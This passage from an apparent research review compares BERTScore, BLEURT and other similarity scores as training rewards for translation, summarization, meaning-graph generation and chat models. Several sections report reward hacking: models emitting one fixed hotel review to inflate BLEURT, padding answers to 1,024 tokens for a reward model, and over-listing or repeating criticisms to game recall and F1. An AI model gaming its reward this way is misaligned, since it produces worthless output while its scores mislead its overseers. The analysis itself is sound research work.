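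In Turkish, SimiLe had the highest BLEU score, but its human rating was significantly lower than the others. Wieting and colleagues found that repetition was a serious problem in these translations and suggested that SimiLe needs a network that already translates reasonably well. The length penalty can't prevent repetition that replaces other content. For the reference "We are talking about the 21st century: servants.", the SimiLe network produced "In the 21st century, the 21st century is servants", which is only one word longer, so the penalty reduces its reward by at most 6 percent. The network without a reward produced the same sentence. One copy received a human score of 1 and the other 0, which shows how noisy single ratings are.

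SimiLe helped with some of the words that matter most for accuracy. Wieting and colleagues used F1 scores to measure how accurately the networks produced different kinds of words. Averaged over the four languages, SimiLe beat the BLEU reward by 1.48 points on numbers and 0.65 on proper nouns, but by only 0.13 on verbs and 0.03 on words such as "the". They cite earlier findings that nouns, names and numbers contribute most to sentence vectors of this kind. However, a translation can include the right name and still be wrong. For "Prof. Dr. Caglar continued:", the SimiLe network wrote "There are no Dr. Caglar." It was the only system to include the name, but its translation was rated 0. The other two wrote "They also reminded them" and got a 3.

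SIM could also penalize a contradiction. For the reference "All that stuff sure does take a toll", the network trained on BLEU produced "None of this takes a toll", and the one trained on SimiLe produced "All of this is certain to take its toll". SIM was 22.7 points higher for the correct translation, while BLEU was 7.1 points higher for the wrong one.

### Did the reward cause the gains?

These improvements in BLEU are so small that the reward may not have caused them. Choshen and colleagues trained a German-to-English network by REINFORCE on a BLEU reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they gave every output a reward of 1, it rose to 30.72. They suspect that much of the gain came from making already probable words more probable. Their simulations suggest that this kind of training rarely moves a word to first place unless it already ranks second or third. When their network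 did not rank the right word first, it ranked that word fourth or lower about half the time.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, got a different result. In their main comparison, BLEU started at 34.12. A constant reward left it practically unchanged at 34.13, while minimum risk training with a BLEU reward raised it to 34.68. The reward mattered far more when a network trained on one collection had to adapt to another. In that case, minimum risk training raised BLEU from 20.35 to 27.08, and a constant reward didn't change it.

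A constant reward could not explain the SimiLe results. If all candidates get the same reward, each reward equals the expected reward and minimum risk training changes nothing. The SimiLe and BLEU runs also used the same algorithm, so the difference between them must come from the rewards or from chance. But when a BERTScore reward raises BLEU by only a few tenths of a point over the starting network, researchers need a control run before attributing the gain to the similarity measure.

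### Cross-encoders and image captions

In *Using Semantic Similarity as Reward for Reinforcement Learning in Sentence Generation*, Yasui, Tsuruoka and Nagata (2019) trained BERT as a cross-encoder on human similarity ratings. They used its predictions as a REINFORCE reward for German-to-English translation, combined with a small share of next-word loss. This reward raised BLEU by 1.0 to 2.5 points on their four test sets. GLEU, a reward based on word overlap, raised BLEU more on all four, though the difference was only 0.03 points on one. The translation model trained with the cross-encoder reward scored highest on the cross-encoder's own similarity estimates.

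Yasui and colleagues had hoped for paraphrases, but found few. They suggest that next-word training had never encouraged the network to write any. Some translations also failed to end properly. The software removed the end-of-sentence marker before scoring, so the reward gave no information about whether the network had stopped at the right point. The researchers call their results inconclusive and say that human evaluation is still needed.

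*Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) compares an embedding reward with a cross-encoder reward in Thai. The embedding reward led to much shorter outputs and was harder to inflate with longer text, but it gave weaker guidance on meaning. The Tibetan experiment used embeddings because no reliable language model was available to serve as the cross-encoder. An encoder trained on translation pairs can compare texts in different languages, which makes it useful where data are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) builds its reward on such an encoder.

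In image captioning, similarity rewards raised some automatic scores and lowered others. In *Transfer Reward Learning for Policy Gradient-Based Text Generation*, O'Neill and Bollegala (2019) used two sentence encoders, InferSent and Skip-thought, to reward captions. On the larger of their two datasets, replacing a BLEU reward with InferSent raised word mover's similarity from 73.09 to 80.26 and the overlap score CIDEr from 93.41 to 105.68. BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, fell from 34.57 to 31.24. O'Neill and Bollegala present the loss of overlap as a gain in diversity, but they did not have people judge whether the captions were better.

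### Differentiating BERTScore directly

Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi (2021), in *BERTTune*, trained translators on BERTScore without a policy gradient. Instead of picking one token at each position, BERTTune passes BERT the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

ē = Σ pᵢ eᵢ

If the translator gives "raised" a probability of 0.7, "increased" 0.2 and "cut" 0.1, the average is 0.7 times the vector for "raised", plus 0.2 times the vector for "increased", plus 0.1 times the vector for "cut". BERT computes contextual vectors from these averages, and BERTScore's F1 measures their similarity to the reference's vectors. Every step is differentiable, but the translator and BERT must share a vocabulary.

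A blend of several words may not resemble any real word. The most successful variant, Gumbel-Softmax, therefore adds random noise to the log-probabilities and sharpens them until nearly all the weight falls on one token. The noise changes which token that is, so training also covers alternatives. During training, the translation model still predicted each token from the preceding reference tokens rather than from its own output, so BERTTune doesn't address exposure bias.

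| Direction | BLEU before | BLEU after | BERTScore before | BERTScore after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 33.61 | 33.97 | 77.56 | 78.32 |
| Chinese to English | 18.28 | 18.39 | 68.04 | 68.45 |
| English to Turkish | 17.68 | 18.26 | 76.55 | 76.75 |
| English to Spanish | 37.80 | 37.96 | 79.31 | 79.33 |

These are averages over three runs with Gumbel-Softmax. The gains are small and did not last as training continued. On separate German-to-English validation data, BERTScore peaked in the second pass through the training set and was back near its starting level by the fourth. BLEU fell there while BERTScore rose, although both rose on the test set. The loss contained only BERTScore, with no next-word term.

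Jauregi Unanue and colleagues collected no human ratings, but they print some examples of real improvements. The original network mistranslated the name of the singer Bono, writing "bonobos are also a ted prize winner", and all three BERTTune variants corrected it. In another case, the original network wrote "part of the world record" where the reference had "part of national statistics". BERTTune got the phrase right and paraphrased "in the next decade or two" as "in 10 or 20 years". Its BERTScore was 72.36, compared with 72.10 for the wrong translation. The researchers conclude that a small gain in BERTScore can reflect a large gain in quality. But a harmless change of wording or a slightly different sentence opening could easily change the score by more than 0.26 points.

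### Six scores as training targets

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of rewards for translation. They trained networks to translate between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They then fine-tuned them with minimum risk training on one score at a time and measured how the other scores changed. Beam search supplied 12 candidates for each sentence.

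Besides BLEU and BERTScore, they tested BARTScore, which is based on the probability that the network BART assigns to a text, and three networks trained on human ratings of translations: BLEURT, COMET and UniTE. COMET takes the source as input as well as the reference, and they used UniTE both with and without the source. The table gives the relative changes for English to German when each reward was at its highest.

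| Reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| BERTScore | +0.70% | +0.69% | +0.71% | +4.61% |
| BARTScore | −100.00% | −176.84% | −79.78% | −574.39% |
| BLEURT | −100.00% | −107.48% | +14.96% | −435.00% |
| COMET | −14.79% | −3.01% | +1.65% | +13.38% |
| UniTE, without source | −31.69% | −11.51% | −0.37% | +2.66% |
| UniTE, with source | −39.08% | −15.27% | −2.39% | −4.28% |

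A drop of more than 100 percent means the score fell below zero. The network trained on BLEURT had stopped translating. It wrote the same garbled German hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical one for another 386. BLEURT scored the review at 0.87 even when the reference was just "123". Yan and colleagues traced the review to the training data, which contain many similar ones, so it was easy for the network to produce.

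Training on BARTScore led to another kind of nonsense. From German to English, the most frequent output was "Mallorca!" over and over. BARTScore caused a collapse in every direction except Finnish to English. BLEURT caused one only in translation out of English, and the collapse was less complete into Finnish, where BLEU fell by 51 percent. In translation into English, training on BLEURT lowered BLEU by 1 to 7 percent.

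BERTScore never caused a collapse:

| Direction | Steps to highest BERTScore | BERTScore | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 100 | +0.69% | +0.70% | +4.61% |
| German to English | 50 | +0.12% | 0.00% | +0.65% |
| English to Chinese | 250 | +0.88% | +0.27% | +1.55% |
| Chinese to English | 200 | +0.80% | +0.44% | +6.05% |
| English to Finnish | 250 | +0.42% | −0.70% | −0.12% |
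| Finnish to English | 300 | +0.13% | −1.84% | +0.58% |

### Was BERTScore robust, or did it barely move the network?

Training on BERTScore hardly changed the translations, at least by BERTScore's own measure. The score rose by less than 1 percent in every direction, and the 0.70 percent increase in BLEU for English to German is only 0.2 points. The figures describe each network at its highest score, which the BERTScore runs reached after 50 to 300 training steps. The BLEURT run on English to German peaked after 5,750 steps, which gave the network far longer to drift. On German to English, the BLEURT run peaked after 100 steps, when BLEU had fallen by only 1.27 percent. Even the English to German run improved COMET and UniTE scores early in training, before it collapsed.

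Training continued past the early peak without reaching a higher BERTScore, so the optimizer found no way to inflate the score. It did find ways to inflate BLEURT and BARTScore, starting from the same network and using the same beam width of 12. BERTScore's formula may explain the difference, because it matches an output's tokens to those of each reference, so a fixed hotel review can't score well against all of them. When BLEURT training produced those reviews, BERTScore fell below zero, which is possible for a rescaled score.

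BERTScore is therefore more robust against unrelated text than BLEURT and BARTScore. The experiment is a weaker test of subtler faults, because beam search returns the most probable translations. These often differ in only a few words, so the training candidates varied little. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of generating candidates might change the results. Random sampling, which GRPO uses, would produce less probable outputs, and some of them might exploit BERTScore in ways that the beam search candidates did not.

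They also point out that comparing automatic scores can't reveal a fault that all of them share. A translation with one wrong name could still score well on both BLEU and BERTScore because most of its words are right. Since there are no human ratings, the 4.61 percent rise in COMET is the best evidence that the English-to-German translations improved, and there is hardly any such evidence for Finnish.

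BERTScore was more useful when combined with a less stable reward. When Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT and BERTScore together, the hotel reviews disappeared, BLEU and BERTScore held roughly steady, and COMET and UniTE improved clearly. They measured repetition by the entropy of the outputs, which reaches its maximum of 11.55 bits when all 3,003 translations are different. Entropy was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone and 11.55 with the combination. Adding next-word loss with a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 also kept training on BLEURT stable. So did combining BLEURT with COMET, which suggests that a second score with different weaknesses can stabilize training even if it doesn't match words.

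### From meaning graphs to sentences

Jin and Gildea moved from translation to generating sentences from Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) graphs. Each graph represents the meaning of one sentence, with concepts such as "team" and "participate" as nodes and the relations between them as edges. Because the graph fixes most of the content but not the wording, a similarity reward should suit this task well.

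All the models were the small version of T5 (60 million parameters), fine-tuned on about 36,000 pairs of graphs and sentences written out as plain sequences. One model had only next-word training. The others used self-critical training in a mixed loss, with rewards based on BLEU, greedy BERTScore matching, soft matching or one-to-one matching. METEOR and chrF in the table are two more overlap scores, which count matching words and matching character sequences, respectively.

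| Training | BLEU | METEOR | chrF | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 36.37 | 39.94 | 65.68 | 56.30 |
| BLEU reward | 37.06 | 40.30 | 66.19 | 56.08 |
| Greedy matching | 36.06 | 39.85 | 65.23 | 55.45 |
| Soft matching | 36.91 | 40.34 | 66.07 | 55.96 |
| One-to-one matching | 37.65 | 40.61 | 66.55 | 57.01 |

One-to-one matching ranked first on all four scores, including BLEU, where it beat the BLEU reward. Greedy matching ranked last on all four, below training without a reward. By contrast, BERTScore rewards usually raised word overlap in the summarization and translation experiments.

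The choice of embeddings may be part of the explanation. Jin and Gildea used T5's lowest-level token embeddings, which saves memory, instead of BERT's contextual embeddings. A token's vector at that level presumably doesn't depend on its neighbors, so a repeated word matches the reference exactly as well as the first copy. With contextual vectors, repetition changes the match a little, as the "euro euro" headline showed. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against greedy matching of fixed vectors, but weaker evidence against the BERTScore that other researchers used.

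The only evidence that greedy matching caused repetition is one printed example, about defrosted bacteria. The model trained with greedy matching produced "the bacterium was certainly not known to die of all the bacteriums". Its output uses a form of "bacterium" three times, compared with twice for the model trained with one-to-one matching. Jin and Gildea did not count repetitions over the whole test set.

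Their case on overfitting is better documented. On the development data, the model trained only on next-word prediction stopped improving after 18 passes, while the one with the one-to-one reward kept improving for much longer. They already suspected from BERTTune's early peak that BERT's vectors suit some kinds of text badly, which was another reason to use the generator's own vectors. But they didn't test a version with BERT's vectors, so the longer improvement could come from the choice of vectors, the one-to-one matching or the large share of next-word loss.

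## What happens when large language models are trained on these rewards?

In the most direct test, training on BERTScore left a 3-billion-parameter language model's answers about as good as before and made a smaller model's answers much worse. As with BART's news summaries, the references were probably part of the problem, since many were worse than what the models could already write. Two systems from 2026 improved while training on a similarity reward, but both combined it with other rewards.

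### Four rewards for the same models

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The 29,536 training prompts came from three collections. ELI5 contains questions and users' answers from a Reddit forum, Alpaca contains instructions answered by an older OpenAI model, and LongForm pairs existing documents with instructions that a language model wrote to fit them. The answers in these collections, which average 185 words, served as references.

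For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and a reward scored them. One run used ROUGE-L and another used BERTScore. A third used GRM-llama-3B, a reward model trained on pairs of answers to score the preferred one higher. It needs no reference answer. The fourth run used PrefBERT, a small scorer that the researchers built.

PrefBERT is a cross-encoder with 150 million parameters. It condenses the reference and the answer into one vector h and predicts the answer's quality as

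r = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are learned weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training data were about 19,000 answers with ratings s from 1 to 5, some from people and some from a language model. Each rating became a target of (s − 1)/4, so a 4 turned into 0.75, and training reduced the squared difference between prediction and target. PrefBERT therefore sees the same two texts as BERTScore, but it learned from ratings what makes an answer good. That can include qualities that have nothing to do with the reference, such as a clear layout.

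GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers to 3,346 test prompts from 1 to 5, with access to the reference answers. Four of the paper's authors rated answers from the 3-billion-parameter models on the same scale.

| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, human | 3B, words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
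| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM-llama-3B reward | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Next-word, on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

BERTScore training lowered GPT-4's ratings of both models. The share of the smaller model's answers rated at least 4 fell from 38.9 to 6.5 percent. Human raters saw almost no change in the larger model. Neither BERTScore nor ROUGE-L was consistently the better reward. BERTScore did better in GPT-4's ratings of the larger model, while ROUGE-L did better in GPT-4's ratings of the smaller model and in the human ratings of the larger one.

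The reward model's results give reason to doubt GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 ranked the models trained on GRM-llama-3B first at both sizes, but the human raters ranked the larger one second to last. That model had learned to write longer answers because they earned higher rewards. By step 60, it was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens, and its test answers averaged 710 words. If GPT-4 overlooks such padding, it might also mark down answers for being short, so the larger BERTScore model's drop of 0.10 points is weak evidence of harm. The smaller BERTScore model's drop of 0.74 points is too large to dismiss this way.

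### How solid are the human ratings?

The four raters did not see which model had written each answer, but they could often have guessed from the style, so raters who had built PrefBERT and knew its tendencies were not truly blind. Structured formatting such as headings and bullet points appeared in 81 percent of the PrefBERT model's answers, compared with 24 percent of the BERTScore model's and 29 percent of the starting model's. All five PrefBERT answers printed in the paper begin with "Certainly!", and none of the other models' printed answers do.

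The overall human ratings also appear to be miscalculated. The PrefBERT model was rated 3.55 on ELI5, 3.60 on LongForm and 3.50 on Alpaca, but its overall rating is given as 3.36, which can't be an average of the three because it is lower than all of them. Li, Chang and colleagues describe a sample of 50 prompts from each collection, so the overall rating would be 3.55. The same calculation gives 3.27 for the starting model, 3.20 for the ROUGE-L model and 3.18 for the BERTScore model. On these figures, PrefBERT's lead is larger than in the paper's overall ratings, and BERTScore training slightly lowered the starting model's rating instead of raising it.

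The overall success rates, the shares of answers rated 4 or 5, also don't fit a sample of 150 prompts. The rates are 37.80 percent for the starting model, 41.46 for the BERTScore model and 13.41 for the next-word model, which exactly match 31, 34 and 11 successes out of 82. If each model had only 82 ratings, PrefBERT's success rate of 51.0 percent would be about 1.7 standard errors above the starting model's and 1.2 above the BERTScore model's, treating the ratings as independent. PrefBERT probably did improve the answers, since GPT-4's evaluations showed large gains at both sizes, but the human ratings alone would not be enough to establish this.

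Some of the printed answers suggest that the model also learned to raise its PrefBERT score in ways that don't help a reader. One begins with a promise of "a concise breakdown that meticulously follows the request" before giving any information. In another example, the question is who Jagadeesh Kanna is. The reference answer, written by a larger Qwen model, and the starting model's answer both describe an Indian film actor, but the PrefBERT-trained model's answer describes the founder of an online furniture shop. This last answer is preferred in the accompanying analysis for its depth and context, although the rating instructions forbid contradicting the reference.

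### Was the training signal too weak?

Li, Chang and colleagues suspect that ROUGE-L and BERTScore varied too little for the model to learn much from them. During training of the larger model, the average ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 and the average BERTScore reward by 0.25.

These curves aren't enough to answer the question, because they plot the average reward at each step. GRPO updates the model using differences in reward within each group of four answers, regardless of their scale. Rewards of 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A narrow spread therefore doesn't make the updates smaller, though it may make them noisier.

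A flat curve has several possible causes. The reward's ranking of the four answers may be mostly noise, so the updates cancel out over many prompts. The low learning rate and GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model may keep the model from changing much. Or the answers may already be about as similar to the reference as independently written answers can get. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check how often the answer with the higher reward in a group was also the better answer.

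Two of the paper's own results count against the explanation that the signal was weak. The smaller model got worse, so it clearly did respond to training. The BERTScore reward also rose by 0.25, whereas in earlier work, training on BERTScore raised the score of the 2019 news summarizer by about 0.04 and that of the larger customer-service summarizer by about 0.06. Unless much of the 0.25 came from learning the required answer format, the larger model became much more similar to the references without becoming better, which would mean the problem was the target rather than the strength of the signal.

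### The references again

The last row of the ratings table supports this reading. Ordinary next-word training on the same references lowered GPT-4's rating of the larger model from 3.59 to 2.59. Many of the references were evidently worse than what the model could already write. Li, Chang and colleagues point out that ELI5 consists of casual answers, some of which are probably wrong.

The smaller model's rating also fell most on ELI5, where the references are Reddit comments. With the BERTScore reward, it fell by 1.27 points there and by about 0.4 on each of the other two collections. With next-word training, it fell by 1.43 points on ELI5 and by 0.11 on each of the others. The Reddit references don't fully explain the losses, though, because the larger model lost only 0.11 points on ELI5 with the BERTScore reward, compared with 1.71 with next-word training.

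Imitation may also explain why the answers seemed generic. One task is to categorize three AI technologies. The models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore only defined each technology, which the researchers criticize as shallow. But the reference answer they print also consists of three definitions, so a reward for similarity to such a text would favor this kind of answer. They don't print the starting model's answer, which might have been just as generic.

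A word-overlap reward did much better in *BLEUBERI* (2025), by Chang, Kim and colleagues. They trained language models with GRPO, using BLEU as the reward, and the results were competitive with those from reward models on four tests of instruction following. Human raters also found the outputs about equally good. BLEU is a cruder measure than BERTScore, so a better comparison of meaning cannot explain this success. The most likely reason is that the references were high-quality answers. Chang and colleagues also selected difficult prompts, on which a model has more to learn from a good reference. Neither experiment varied the references while keeping the models, prompts and reward fixed, so this explanation remains untested.

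### When the reference is the right answer

One task from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, avoids the problem of poor references. When a language model processes a text, it represents each token as vectors called activations. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to reconstruct a text of up to 64 tokens from a single activation vector. The original text is the only fully correct answer, so the goal is to match it exactly.

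They first trained the reconstructing model on next-word prediction and then applied direct preference optimization, or DPO. This method learns from pairs of outputs in which one, z⁺, counts as better than the other, z⁻. Its loss for one pair is

L(DPO) = −log σ(β [log(p(z⁺) / p₀(z⁺)) − log(p(z⁻) / p₀(z⁻))])

Here p is an output's probability under the model being trained, p₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is 0.693. If training makes the better output about 7.4 times as probable and the worse one about a twentieth as probable, the term in square brackets is 5 and the loss falls to 0.474. The reward only decides which output counts as better, so once a pair is in the training set, a reward gap of 0.5 affects the loss no more than a gap of 0.01.

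For each text, the model wrote eight reconstructions, and those with the highest and lowest reward formed the pair. The better one could not be highly repetitive and had to match the original's names and numbers at least as well as the worse one did. One version used BERTScore to compare each reconstruction with the original. Two others used a language model, Qwen3-32B, which answered a question from the reconstruction alone and then graded its answer against the original. The question was either about the gist of the text or about a detail.

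| Reward used to choose pairs | BERTScore | Gist score | Detail score | Highly repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.8% |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 | 0.0% |
| Gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 | 3.1% |
| Detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 1.5% |

Training on BERTScore changed almost nothing, including BERTScore itself. One possible reason is that next-word training had already taught the model to reproduce the original as closely as it could, so a second reward for closeness had little to add. Weak contrast between the paired outputs is an unlikely reason, because the researchers kept the 18,295 pairs with the largest BERTScore gaps, about as many pairs as the question-based rewards had. A reward based only on matching names and numbers also had very little effect.

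This failure differs from the one in the chat models, where the optimizer raised BERTScore while lowering quality. Here it did not raise BERTScore at all, so the experiment can't show what a reconstruction with a much higher BERTScore would be like. It shows that a model can convey more of a text's content, at least by these question-based scores, while its BERTScore falls by 0.06 to 0.08.

Some of that fall may reflect a real loss of quality. Qwen3-32B supplied both the rewards and the final gist and detail scores, so those scores favor the models trained on its rewards. Training on gist questions also lowered the score for matching names and numbers from 0.232 to 0.201. In the main experiments, Zhao, He and colleagues combined the question rewards with one for names and numbers and repeated the training several times. When Qwen3-4B reconstructed texts from a Llama model's activations, the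 share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 1.5 to 36.6 percent over four rounds. A model can still answer questions from a repetitive text, but a comparison with the original would probably penalize the repetition.

### A similarity reward for Tibetan

The system in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* teaches Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. After brief next-word training on 5,000 examples, GRPO takes over with a reward based on s, the sentence-embedding similarity between the output and the reference:

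r = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) otherwise

The threshold τ is set at roughly the similarity the model reached after the first stage. With τ = 0.5, similarities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become rewards of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The model learns nothing from the difference between the two lowest similarities, and that difference may well be noise. The threshold matters most when some outputs in a group fall below it. A second reward is 1 if the output stays in one language and 0 otherwise. The similarity reward has a weight of 1.5 and the language reward a weight of 1.

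Training on these rewards improved on the first stage, raising BLEU from 0.395 to 0.452 for translation and ROUGE-L from 0.220 to 0.253 for headlines. A more demanding comparison is with a model trained on all the same data by next-word prediction. GPT-5.2 evaluated the two models' outputs against the source text, without access to the reference.

| Task and training | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | GPT-5.2 preferred |
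|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, next-word only | 0.601 (BLEU) | 0.828 | 59.2% |
| Translation, similarity reward | 0.452 (BLEU) | 0.716 | 33.5% |
| Headlines, next-word only | 0.310 (ROUGE-L) | 0.650 | 35.1% |
| Headlines, similarity reward | 0.253 (ROUGE-L) | 0.640 | 51.2% |

In both tasks, next-word training led to higher embedding similarity than training on embedding similarity itself. For translation, the judge also preferred next-word training by a wide margin. For headlines, it preferred the similarity reward, even though those headlines shared fewer words with the references. Supporters of such rewards would hope for this result, but it rests on one language model's judgments of Tibetan headlines, which no human raters checked.

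The researchers' main claim is that the similarity reward preserves what the model already knew. After translation training, the model trained with this reward averaged 46.97 on a Chinese reading comprehension test, compared with 41.82 for the model trained on next-word prediction. But next-word training also used a learning rate 40 times as high and passed through the data three times instead of once. The lower learning rate and single pass could preserve old skills whatever the reward measures, and the comparison includes no reading comprehension score for a model trained with GRPO on BLEU.

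They did compare several rewards for translation, but judged them only by embedding similarity:

| Reward | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity + language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU + language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU + embedding similarity + language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU + embedding similarity | 0.231 |

The first row's lead over BLEU is expected and is little evidence of better translation. The last row shows how much the results depended on the language check. Without it, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. The researchers call this reward hacking because they think their multilingual encoder would accept a mixture as long as the meaning was right. If so, the similarity reward should have stayed high, but it collapsed to 0.231, which looks more like a breakdown in training.

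### BERTScore as one reward among four

In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to watch a film clip and speak a character's next line. The model describes the scene, reasons about it, and then speaks. Training uses four rewards. A format reward checks the structure, an image reward compares the description with frames from the clip, and BERTScore compares the spoken line with a reference line from the film or from a language model's script. A prediction reward measures how much the description and reasoning help a frozen copy of the model predict the reference line, and penalizes reasoning that copies the answer.

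Adding such rewards together normally lets the one with the widest spread dominate. To avoid this, the researchers standardized each reward separately within the group before adding them:

A = Σₖ wₖ (rₖ − meanₖ) / standard deviationₖ

The sum of the four rewards gives format and BERTScore weights of 1 and the other two weights of 0.8. With each reward standardized separately, rescaling BERTScore makes no difference, even though it is only one of four rewards. The drawback is that BERTScore keeps its full weight even when the candidate lines all have nearly the same score.

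GPT-5-mini rated the lines from 0 to 100 for how well they fit the scene, how well they fit the character in that situation, and how natural they sounded. The table shows the averages.

| Training | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.17 |
| Next-word training on 2,300 examples | 69.79 |
| All four rewards | 73.13 |
| Without the image reward | 72.44 |
| Without the prediction reward | 69.90 |
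| BERTScore weighted 1.2, the others 1.0 | 70.26 |

The full system improved, and human raters also preferred its lines. Five raters who knew the films compared lines for 300 test items. They judged that the full system's lines fit the character and situation better than those from the model with next-word training in 64 percent of cases and worse in 15 percent. They rated its lines more natural in 40 percent of cases and less natural in 28 percent.

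BERTScore appears to have contributed little to this success. Wang, Shi and colleagues did not train a version without it, but when they removed the prediction reward and kept BERTScore, the format reward and the image reward, the system averaged only 0.11 points more than with next-word training. The researchers credit BERTScore with most of the system's naturalness, but this version scored 72.24 on naturalness, barely above the 72.08 of next-word training.

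Giving BERTScore more weight seems to have hurt performance. With all four weights at 1.0, the rating for fitting the character was 70.54, and it fell to 67.29 when BERTScore's weight was raised to 1.2. The researchers suspect that the model started optimizing for surface similarity to the reference line. That makes sense for dialogue, since a character could say many things that share nothing with the scripted line. But a three-point drop is suspiciously large for such a small change, and could partly reflect luck if each setting was trained only once, as in the main experiments.

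### How a model games recall

A reward can also fail because a model learns an easy way to cover everything in the reference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* while training models to compare two answers, write a critique and name the better one. Such a model can pick the right answer for bad reasons, so the researchers also rewarded critiques that resembled a human's. Another language model extracted the arguments from the model's critique and the human's, then counted how many matched. This reward compared meaning without using embeddings but, like BERTScore, had recall, precision and F1 scores.

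Before training, they tested several versions of this measure on 49 critiques that they had labeled as sound or flawed. Recall over all arguments, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the matching, classified 46 of them correctly, more than any other version. But when recall was used as the reward, the model learned to write too many criticisms, which raised its reward and lowered its performance on benchmarks. If a human makes two points and the model makes ten that include both, recall is a perfect 1 while precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. The test on finished critiques did not reveal this problem because no model had yet been rewarded for recall.

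F1 worked as a reward for longer, but after extended training the model began to repeat the same criticism. Repeating a correct point can raise F1. Suppose the human makes two points, and the model makes one of them along with two irrelevant ones. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40. If the model states its correct point five times and the comparison counts every copy as a match, precision rises to 5/7 and F1 to 0.59. In this system, a critique received a reward of 1 if F1 passed 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the repetition would earn the reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the comparing model to look for repeated arguments first.

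BERTScore's greedy matching could be exploited in a similar way, and a chat model with a limit of 1,024 tokens has far more room to do so than a summarizer with a limit of 100. However, the larger chat model trained on BERTScore's F1 did not exploit it. Its answers became slightly shorter, and its share of repeated word pairs hardly changed, going from 4.69 percent before training to 4.55 percent after. The model trained on ROUGE-L repeated 8.59 percent of its word pairs.

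## What does choosing among candidates by embedding similarity favor?

A similarity score can also improve a generator's output without any change to the generator. The generator writes several candidates, and the score is used to choose one. A trained reranker predicts which candidate would score best against a reference, without access to that reference. Minimum Bayes risk decoding needs no references and keeps the candidate most similar, on average, to the others. This favors whatever the generator writes most often, so it filters out fabrications that appear in only one candidate but keeps mistakes that most candidates share.

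### How much better is the best candidate?

*SummaReranker* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022) measured how much scores would improve if the best candidate were always chosen. On CNN/Daily Mail, PEGASUS's top summary from beam search had a ROUGE-1 of 44.23 and a BERTScore of 87.39. Among 15 candidates from diverse beam search, a variant that makes the candidates differ more from one another, the best ROUGE-1 against the reference averaged 54.30 and the best BERTScore 88.97. With 60 candidates from four generation methods, these rose to 57.70 and 89.58.

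Their reranker, also called SummaReranker, has to find good candidates without the reference. RoBERTa-large reads the article and one candidate together, and small networks on top of it estimate, for each metric, the probability q that this candidate is the best in its pool. The loss for one metric is

L = −z log q − (1 − z) log(1 − q)

where z is 1 for the best candidate and 0 for any other. A q of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the candidate really is the best and 1.61 if it isn't. Training uses only the best and worst candidates for each article. In use, the reranker picks the candidate with the highest sum of probabilities over all its metrics.

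A generator writes better summaries of articles it was trained on, so a reranker trained on those summaries would be given worse candidates on new articles. Ravaut and colleagues therefore trained two generators, each on half of the articles, and had each one write candidates for the half it wasn't trained on.

The table shows what the reranker achieved with 30 PEGASUS candidates per article.

| Metrics the reranker learned to predict | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BARTScore |
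|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (diverse beam search alone) | 44.56 | 41.58 | 87.36 | −2.81 |
| Three ROUGE scores | 47.16 | 43.87 | 87.74 | −2.71 |
| BERTScore and BARTScore | 45.00 | 41.93 | 87.56 | −2.55 |
| All five | 46.59 | 43.45 | 87.77 | −2.58 |

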